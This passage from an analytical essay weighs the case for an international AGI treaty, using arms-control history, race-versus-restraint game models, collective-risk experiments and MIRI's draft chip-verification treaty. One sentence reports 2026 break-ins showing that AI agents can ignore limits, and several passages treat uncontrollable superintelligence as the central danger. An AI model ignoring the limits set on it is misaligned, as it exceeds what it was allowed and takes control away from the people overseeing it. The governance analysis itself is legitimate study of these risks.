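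This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but it has limits. A government's readiness to sign agreements on trade or pollution may reveal little about whether it secretly wants a bomb. Few countries pursued one in those decades, so a handful of cases can change the result. There were also fewer non-members to compare over time. By 2000 only Cuba, India, Israel and Pakistan remained outside the NPT, and all but Cuba had the bomb.

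Earlier studies disagreed about whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduced proliferation. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, Fuhrmann and Lupu counted 13 such studies. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. No method can show us what would have happened without the treaty.

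Alliances explain some of the restraint. West Germany and Japan could have built nuclear weapons but relied on the United States to defend them. American pressure also mattered. In the mid-1970s, the United States threatened to reduce its support for South Korea, which then dropped its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. Cost and domestic politics played a part too. South Africa secretly built six bombs, then dismantled them as apartheid was ending and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

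But some of these explanations are compatible with the NPT having helped. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. The United States and Canada then threatened to withhold nuclear technology from countries that had not ratified the treaty. Without an agreed standard and inspectors, they would have found it harder to apply this pressure and check whether it had worked. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the superpowers colluded to restrain their own allies through the treaty. CSIS accepts that this fits the Cold War but points out that China, France, Argentina and Brazil joined after it ended, and that members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

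CSIS concludes that the NPT has at least made nuclear weapons harder to build and their development easier to stop. That seems right, although the treaty probably worked best where a powerful country was already trying to prevent proliferation.

### North Korea

Critics of AI treaties often point out that North Korea signed the NPT and built nuclear weapons anyway. It joined in 1985, when it hoped to get power reactors from the Soviet Union, but did not let inspectors check its declaration until 1992. The inspectors' samples soon indicated that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to visit two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its decision one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect.

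In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest of the required notice period in 1993. It tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

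Defenders of the treaty answer that North Korea, though very determined, took 21 years to get from joining the treaty to testing a nuclear weapon. CSIS adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while it remained under the treaty and its inspections. However, the NPT deserves only some of the credit for the 21 years. North Korea was poor, and American intelligence thought in the early 1990s that it might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The 1994 deal also kept its reactor idle for eight years, though the inspectors' discovery led to the crisis that produced that deal.

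The same 21-year delay could be much more useful with AGI, because researchers might use the time to learn how to control a superintelligence. Nobody made nuclear weapons harmless in that time, and North Korea still has them. But North Korea had to run a reactor for years to make plutonium, while a country that left an AI treaty with its chips and trained models might resume within weeks. An AI treaty with the kind of exit clause North Korea used would therefore give much less warning.

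### Iran

Iran has been a member of the NPT since 1970. For years it hid an enrichment programme, which Iranian exiles exposed in 2002 and IAEA inspectors then described in detail. The agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed a series of sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran later went far beyond the limits.

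The IAEA's board formally found Iran in breach of its safeguards duties in June 2025. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined the attacks. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. A statement by the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS, puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% at 440 kilograms in June 2025, which would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In September 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA board that inspectors had not seen this material for over a year. According to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), Iran had also not told the agency exactly where its fourth declared enrichment plant was.

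The IAEA's board voted by 23 to three on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association considers Council action unlikely because Russia and China can veto it (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran's foreign ministry blamed the supposed breach on the American and Israeli attacks (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran's ambassador said the strikes had made safe access to the sites physically impossible. The four Western governments answered that the IAEA saw no technical or safety reason to stay away.

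A second and larger war began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran again. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the fighting, but the follow-up talks ran past their August deadline without a clear result. In September the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council said that whether Iran left the NPT would depend on how the United States behaved, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). Members of parliament were debating an exit in November, Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported. On 23 November the foreign ministry said that Iran was still a member and had not decided to leave, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik.

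Iran had no tested nuclear weapon at that point, more than 20 years after its secret plants were exposed. Inspections, sanctions, the 2015 deal, sabotage, bombing and Iran's own caution all contributed to that, and nobody can say how much each did. The Security Council's response depended on relations among the great powers as well as on Iran's compliance. Russia and China let sanctions pass in 2006 but opposed the report in 2026.

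The strikes damaged enrichment plants, but they also caused inspectors to lose track of the uranium. Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb data centres whose owners refuse monitoring could have a similar result if those owners moved or hid their remaining chips.

### The nuclear powers' side of the bargain

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a joint document for the third time in a row. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report that an important obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites.

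Flatoff and Kimball found that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, despite their many disagreements at the conference, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames their unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously. The failure to agree on a document does not cancel anyone's duties under the treaty, but it gives the other members more reason to feel that they kept their half of the bargain and the nuclear powers did not.

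The nuclear powers have cut their arsenals, though mostly through separate agreements. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 now. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while inspectors from both countries watched. Both governments wanted cheaper and safer forces, and in the late 1980s each came to think the other did too.

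Arms control treaties have ended when one side decided it would do better without them. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences. It left the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

The last agreement of this kind was New START, signed in 2010, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, according to PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but promised to stay within the limits. In September 2025 he offered to observe them for another year after the treaty expired. The offer did not include verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. *New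 START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump told a reporter the offer sounded like a good idea, but that the United States had not officially replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

For the first time in more than half a century, no treaty limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. Trump wants China to join a new pact, but China has refused, according to the Associated Press (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cites reports that Russia and the United States will keep talking, but describes both as seemingly ready to deploy more weapons. China has a much smaller arsenal than either and sees little reason to accept limits while it is catching up, and it might resist limits on AI for the same reason.

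Nuclear testing is unusual because the major powers have largely followed a treaty that never took effect. They had all stopped test explosions by 1996, when they signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The United States and China never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's network of sensors still runs, and has detected every test that North Korea announced. Small tests are much harder to detect, and American officials accuse China of secretly conducting one in 2020. By the 1990s the older nuclear powers had already learned a great deal from testing, so they gave up less by stopping than a newcomer would have.

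### Biological weapons, without inspectors

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. President Nixon's advisers thought the weapons added little to the nuclear arsenal and that poorer countries might copy them cheaply. In 1972 governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making or stockpiling them. It took effect in 1975 with no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

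The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories whose official purpose was to make medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people who lived or worked downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak, but foreign scientists could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until the 1990s.

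Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Governments then spent years negotiating inspections for the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would probably miss cheating and might expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research.

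That objection had some merit, since a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory and a small one is easy to hide. Research on better AI algorithms could be just as hard to observe. Large training runs are easier to find because they need many chips, which supporters of AI treaties compare with uranium.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest case of a great power secretly breaking a major arms treaty on a huge scale. It did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, because the United States could still have answered any attack with nuclear weapons. A government that gave up AGI might have no comparable way to respond if its rival secretly kept developing it. An AGI treaty would therefore need much better ways to detect cheating than the biological weapons treaty had.

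### Chemical weapons, with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, provides for inspections, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention. Members must declare and destroy their chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to watch the destruction. Inspectors also visit civilian factories that handle chemicals useful for weapons. Members restrict trade in some of those chemicals with countries outside the convention, much as the ozone treaty did with CFCs.

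Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline and at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. No other treaty has eliminated so much of a whole class of weapons with inspectors verifying the destruction. But Washington and Moscow could easily spare these weapons because wind makes gas unreliable, soldiers can wear masks, and both countries had nuclear weapons.

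Syria did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2013, after a sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. Under a deal between the United States and Russia, Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries shipped out and destroyed. But Syria had not declared everything, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that its forces used chlorine in several later attacks and sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017.

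Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. OPCW members partly got round the veto in 2018 by voting to let the organisation itself name those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. These steps established who was guilty but did not stop the government from using chemical weapons when it thought it needed them. Removing 1,300 tonnes of chemicals still made Syrian civilians safer.

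The convention also allows a member to demand a surprise inspection of almost any site in another member's territory. This power should make secret stocks much riskier to keep, but members have been unwilling to use it, partly because they fear retaliation. In 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. The next year Britain accused Russia of a nerve agent attack in Salisbury but did not demand an inspection. Members of an AI treaty with the same rule might be just as unwilling to use it.

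*Our WMD treaties are working*, an article on the Canadian Pugwash Group's site, argues that the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have all curbed the weapons' spread and use. The case is strongest for chemical weapons, because inspectors could see that stockpiles were shrinking. It is hardest to make for biological weapons, because few countries had used them in war even before 1945, few have since, and for decades nobody could have known whether the ban was working.

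### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 of its strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. Moscow controlled the launch codes, although Ukrainian engineers might eventually have bypassed them. In December 1994 Ukraine joined the NPT as a country without nuclear weapons. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine sent the last warheads to Russia in 1996.

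Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Critics of an AI treaty take this as proof that great powers ignore their promises whenever they like. Russia did break its promise openly. It suffered heavy sanctions and many deaths as a result of the war, but it did not give up what it had taken.

The Budapest Memorandum was very weak. Its English text gave Ukraine "assurances", a word American negotiators chose because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight. The United States and Britain promised little more than to consult and, if anyone threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, to go to the Security Council. The memorandum provided for no inspectors or penalties, and it did not require the large amounts of arms and money that the two countries later sent. By the time Russia invaded, Ukraine had given up the nuclear weapons that might have deterred it.

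Ukraine's case is better evidence about promises of future good behaviour than about limits that inspectors can check. A missile treaty requires each side to destroy missiles, and each can watch the other do it. But nobody could check in 1994 what a Russian president would want in 2022. A country asked to give up AGI in return for a share of its benefits would face the same problem, and it would be wise to insist on something its partners could not take back, such as chips on its own soil.

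Governments learn a similar lesson from Libya. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their bombs. Each time a great power attacks a country that disarmed, it becomes harder to persuade other governments to disarm.

### When great powers accept limits

These regimes have done most to restrain countries weaker than the ones enforcing them. The NPT probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted few nuclear states. This is fairly good evidence that the United States and China could keep others from acquiring AGI if they agreed to. They would have a strong interest in doing so, as the superpowers did in 1968.

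The record gives much less reason to expect the two governments to restrain themselves. Great powers have rarely kept to a limit once they thought it was against their interests. They withdrew from agreements they no longer wanted, cheated on the biological weapons treaty, where nobody could check compliance, and vetoed action against their allies. Partial limits still helped. Two enemies eliminated thousands of warheads because each accepted cuts to its own arsenal in return for cuts to the other's.

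The third premise can still hold despite this record, since it requires only that common rules could reduce the risk. But an AGI agreement would bind the leading countries only if both governments saw any uncontrolled system, even one built by their own side, as a danger to themselves. Soviet and American leaders came to see nuclear war in a similar way after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests the following year.

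## Whether fear of a shared catastrophe makes states cooperate

A state that builds nuclear weapons hopes to frighten its enemies with them, but an uncontrollable AGI would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. Supporters of a treaty therefore expect governments to treat AGI differently. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no country would want to rush ahead if it understood the danger, because its leaders would fear for their own lives. They add that even North Korea has never used its bombs.

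Many sceptics argue that governments will race anyway because they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue instead in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that states care most about survival, so each would hold back from superintelligence if it trusted the other to do the same.

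### Two states that can race or hold back

Suppose two states each choose whether to race to AGI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone and no catastrophe follows, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race and avoid catastrophe, they spend heavily for little advantage and get 1 each. If at least one state races, a catastrophe occurs with probability d and leaves both states with −95.

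A state that races alone can therefore expect

5 × (1 − d) − 95 × d = 5 − 100d.

A state would get 3 if both it and its rival held back. Racing alone would get it 5 − 100d, which is more than 3 only if d is below 2%. If both states believe d exceeds 2%, neither expects to gain by breaking a pact of mutual restraint.

The calculation changes if the rival is already racing. A state that holds back can then expect −95d, and one that joins the race can expect 1 − 96d. Racing is better by 1 − d, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. The state faces the danger either way, and racing gives it a chance to avoid defeat.

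| | Payoff if d is 1% | Payoff if d is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, −0.95 for the other | 0 for the racer, −4.75 for the other |
| Both race | 0.04 each | −3.8 each |

At a 1% risk of catastrophe, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 5%, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and an all-out race are both stable. Fear of catastrophe then makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both states prefer mutual restraint but each will race if it expects the other to.

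The greater the danger, the less a state needs to trust its rival. If the danger is 5%, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 24% likely to do the same, but if the danger is 2.5%, it would need to be 66% sure.

The 2% figure comes from invented payoffs, so it is not an estimate of how dangerous AGI must be in reality. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a more general rule. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint can hold once the probability of catastrophe passes 10%. That threshold falls to 1% if catastrophe is 99 times as bad, and rises to 50% if the two are equal. One commenter objected that a leader might value winning almost as much as survival, since a superintelligence could cure ageing. The teacher doubted that many government officials think about that.

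*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches a similar result. In their model, the gain from racing is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place. If racing raised a state's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, and winning were worth 10 more than losing, the gain would be 3. Mutual restraint becomes stable when the expected harm to everyone is larger than that gain. But in every game they analysed, a state that expects its rival to race wants to race too.

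### When the race is already under way

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of catastrophe no longer restrains states once a race has begun. A state would bear the loss from a catastrophe whether it raced or waited, so that loss doesn't affect its choice. The same is true in the two-state example, where a state whose rival races faces the loss of 95d whatever it does. Tan concludes that rational governments could deploy AGI even when they expect to lose from doing so, and that an earlier, smaller disaster would not deter them if the winner could still take everything.

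This fits the behaviour of AI companies well. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, and both have kept developing AI. They may not be acting on their own estimates, or they may expect their rivals to continue even if they stop.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that joining the race adds nothing to the danger. If, in the two-state example, one racer creates a 5% chance of catastrophe and two create a 6% chance, holding back is slightly better even when the other state races, with an expected payoff of −4.75 instead of −4.76. An extra percentage point is quite plausible, because two projects mean two chances of losing control and each may cut corners to beat the other. The answer is different if the rival is certain to build a fatal system first, or if one careful project could prevent disaster.

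Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful. They assume that racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they compare the harm of catastrophe with the value of winning safely. If two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race and there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas imply that both will race when catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above about 8.9 times, each will stop regardless of what the other does. Between those values, stopping requires them to trust each other.

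The upper figure depends on the generous assumption that a state that pauses might still build superintelligence first, and would then do it safely, so pausing lowers the risk even when the rival races. A state that stopped under a real moratorium would have no such chance. The model also implies that the trailing country must fear catastrophe more than the leader does before it will stop, because it has less to lose from a gamble. If so, China might be harder to persuade than the United States. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

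Sharing the winnings could do more than fear to make states cooperate. Tan recommends it, along with making developers liable for the harm they cause. If the winner in the two-state example had to split its payoff of 5 equally, racing alone would bring at most 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. A state facing a racer would also do better to hold back and collect its half. But that state would have to trust a country with a superintelligence to keep its promise to share, and the fate of the Budapest Memorandum gives it little reason for such trust.

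### Groups that play for real money

Researchers can't run controlled experiments on governments, so they have tested similar choices on students. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues used a game to imitate dangerous climate change. They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into the group's common fund. Students kept their remaining money if the fund reached €120, but risked losing all of it if the fund fell short.

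Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk of losing the money was 90%, one of ten did at 50%, and none did at 10%. These results partly match the students' financial incentives. If everyone paid a fair share of €20, each kept €20. If nobody paid, each could expect to keep €36 at the 10% risk, €20 at 50% and only €4 at 90%. A large danger therefore encouraged cooperation, but half the groups still failed at the 90% risk, even though paying fair shares would have left each student with five times as much as they could expect if nobody paid.

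Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, blames those failures mainly on the rules that stopped the students from communicating. Governments can negotiate, and Barrett predicts that players who could negotiate would easily avoid a catastrophe if they knew exactly what would trigger it.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this on 400 students in 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten cost 10 cents each and the others €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each group member 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

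Eight of the ten groups that knew both the threshold and the loss avoided catastrophe. Another ten groups knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all of them avoided it. Disagreement about exactly how bad a catastrophe would be may therefore matter less than people expect.

The other 20 groups knew only that a computerised wheel would pick a threshold between 100 and 200 after they had contributed. Sixteen contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding the catastrophe, and the other four had at most a 20% chance. All 20 suffered it. On average, these groups had proposed contributing about 166 chips each, more than the groups that knew the threshold, but they contributed fewer than 80.

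The students' financial incentives explain much of this. When a group needs exactly 150 chips to avert catastrophe and has exactly 150, a student who withholds one €1 chip loses €15. Barrett writes that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement". When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the student. Adding the 5 cents that every chip earns, the student gets back 20 cents for a chip that costs €1.

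### How much certainty is enough

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied the range of possible thresholds in an experiment with 500 students in 50 groups. In theory, groups should cooperate unless the range is wider than the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip. In this experiment, that limit is 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

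| Possible thresholds, in chips | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 treatment each had at least a 30% chance of escaping catastrophe. When the range was 20 chips or more, only one of 30 groups had any chance, and its chance was 7%. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges match those from 2012 and apparently come from the same groups, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence.

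These students knew from the start how uncertain the threshold was. In reality, scientists might narrow the range only after governments had formed bad habits. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with 240 people at an Australian university in 40 groups of six. Each player had $40 and could pay in $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. A group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money.

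Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120 and had, on average, a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The others knew at first only that it lay between $0 and $240. Those that received no warning had a 42% chance. Some groups learned in the sixth round that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, but their chance was no better, at 38%. Others learned that it lay between $108 and $132. They paid in clearly more afterwards and had a 61% chance, though with so few groups the improvement over 42% could be luck.

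Even with the precise warning, most groups aimed for about $120, or $20 per player, which left a 50% chance of disaster. Paying $22 each would have brought the total to $132 and made the group completely safe, but only two of the ten groups reached that amount.

Uncertainty did less damage in Australia than in Germany, partly because the rules differed. The threshold in Australia could be as low as zero, so every contribution reduced the risk, while the German groups had to contribute at least 100 chips before they reduced it at all.

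### Where the dangerous level of AI might be

Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people could lose control of it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes the danger thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks as largely qualitative. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) warns that disputes over whether a threshold has been crossed can block joint action on AI, as they have on climate.

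This looks like the situation in which the student groups failed. Suppose each small advance in AI is worth 2 to the country that makes it, and one of the next 100 advances, each equally likely, will trigger a catastrophe with a loss of 100. The next advance adds only 1 to the expected loss, so the country goes ahead. If it knew that one of the next ten advances would trigger the catastrophe, the next one would add 10 to the expected loss, and the country would stop.

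Supporters can also reply that, under Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, cooperation can survive more uncertainty when the potential loss is larger. If the students had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, mutual cooperation would have been stable even with a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200. Extinction is an enormous loss, so governments that took it seriously might cooperate despite great uncertainty. But this is an extrapolation from the theory, and the Australian groups left themselves exposed even when complete safety was cheap.

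Incidents could help by making catastrophe seem more likely. In the two-state example, a break-in that raised both governments' estimate of d from 1% to 3% would make mutual restraint possible. Incidents are much less useful for showing where the danger begins. The 2026 break-ins showed that AI agents can ignore limits, but not how much more capable an agent must be before people could no longer stop it. Barrett and Dannenberg caution that early warnings may be false, come too late or never come. A government could also treat an incident as a security fault that engineers had fixed.

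States could instead agree on a limit themselves. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing limits for misuse on the harm that people could be expected to do with a model, and limits for AI that speeds up AI research on the increase in the pace of progress. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, though with large uncertainties, but there was too little data to propose one for biological risks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises setting limits well short of the danger, because tests of AI systems are unreliable. Under this advice, for example, developers would stop several levels before an AI could copy itself.

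An agreed limit would define what counts as a violation and give governments an obvious number to settle on, but it would not frighten them the way a known natural threshold does. The wider the safety margin, the more confident a government can be that slightly exceeding the limit will do no harm. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore recommend penalties such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. An AGI treaty would probably need penalties too, unless its members could somehow discover where the real danger began.

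A single defector can also cause a catastrophe. Of the 200 students who knew their threshold, two contributed far less than they had pledged, and each caused a group to miss it. An AGI treaty could be just as fragile, although the United States and China should find it easier to coordinate than ten students did.

### Students in place of governments

The students played for small sums, and the Australians took home about $20 each on average. More importantly, a student who refused to pay saved a few euros but could not gain power over the others, whereas a government that won the AI race might dominate its rivals. The experiments probably make cooperation look easier than it would be between states competing for AGI.

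The experiments also leave out several things that could help states cooperate. Governments have years to negotiate, can hire experts and can write penalties into a treaty. The German students made one pledge and one contribution, and had no way to punish anyone who lied.

Some experiments resemble real politics a little more closely. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski (2015) divided 18 players into six "countries" of three. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a game by Tavoni and colleagues that had rich and poor players. Non-binding pledges greatly improved the groups' chances of success because the rich could promise to make up for the poor. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, communication helped even culturally mixed groups, but it did not sway committed free riders.

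People with experience of government do not necessarily cooperate better. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. It was a single game with no money at stake, and the players may have acted as rivals because the exercise was about rivalry.

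The student experiments are therefore useful evidence about what helps and hurts cooperation, but their success rates don't indicate how likely the United States and China are to agree on a treaty.

### What leaders believe

Governments act on the danger they perceive, which may differ greatly from the real danger. If AGI had a 20% chance of killing everyone but a president put the chance at 0.1%, the president would see a prisoner's dilemma and race to build it. Critics can therefore accept that extinction would be bad for everyone and still expect states to race.

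Supporters reply that beliefs can change. Roussel and colleagues point to expert warnings since 2023, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park that year, and the public AI safety institutes that followed. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* cites a February 2026 poll in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly. These are signs of growing concern, but signing a declaration is far easier for a government than stopping its leading companies. Roussel and colleagues also note that the need to win elections can push a ruling party towards short-term choices that are bad for the country in the long run.

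Yudkowsky and Soares expect any government convinced of the danger to want a ban. But they concede that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that some state may see the odds that way. They may be conceding too much, because in the two-state example a 5% chance of catastrophe reduces the value of racing alone to 0, while mutual restraint is still worth 3.

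A harder problem is that governments that come to fear AGI may also come to want it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a 2024 passage in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that governments that take AI seriously enough to worry about safety will also see that falling months behind could mean "being permanently left behind". If the payoff for racing alone rose from 5 to 20 in the two-state example, mutual restraint would become stable only once d reached about 15%. Persuading leaders that superintelligence would be powerful could therefore make a treaty less likely, unless they also came to doubt that anyone could control it.

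Both governments would have to be convinced of the danger. If one put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the other at 1%, the less worried one would race whatever its rival did, and the other, expecting this, might race too. Even if both were afraid enough to stop, each would need to know that the other was. Abraham and colleagues conclude that this would require reliable ways to share information and check each other's conduct.

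## Whether an AGI agreement could be checked and enforced

The most detailed plan for checking an agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It contains a draft treaty of 15 articles and the reasons for each. The treaty would control AI mainly through the chips used to train it, because software is very hard to monitor.

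### What the MIRI draft requires

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The two would form an executive council, which could act only when both agreed. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits on training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it, and the technical body can pause it |
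| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The drafters set a lower limit on further training to stop people from greatly improving powerful models they have already downloaded.

The draft measures chips against the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all larger groups of chips. Owners could keep their chips and keep using them to run existing models.

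Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and countries outside the coalition would normally get no chips. At declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check whether the results matched. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

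Under the draft treaty, a government that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each veto inspections on their own soil. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. An AI treaty would be stronger with a similar rule. The draft treaty also relies on American and Chinese intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, who would get asylum if they needed it.

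The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, greatly reduce the compute it needs, or help people train it outside declared sites. It restricts work on better AI chips too. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

The council could respond to a violation by demanding closer monitoring, making the country give up chips or calling for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it or destroy its chips by force, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips before leaving. This is much stricter than the clause North Korea used to leave the NPT, although a country determined to leave might refuse to comply.

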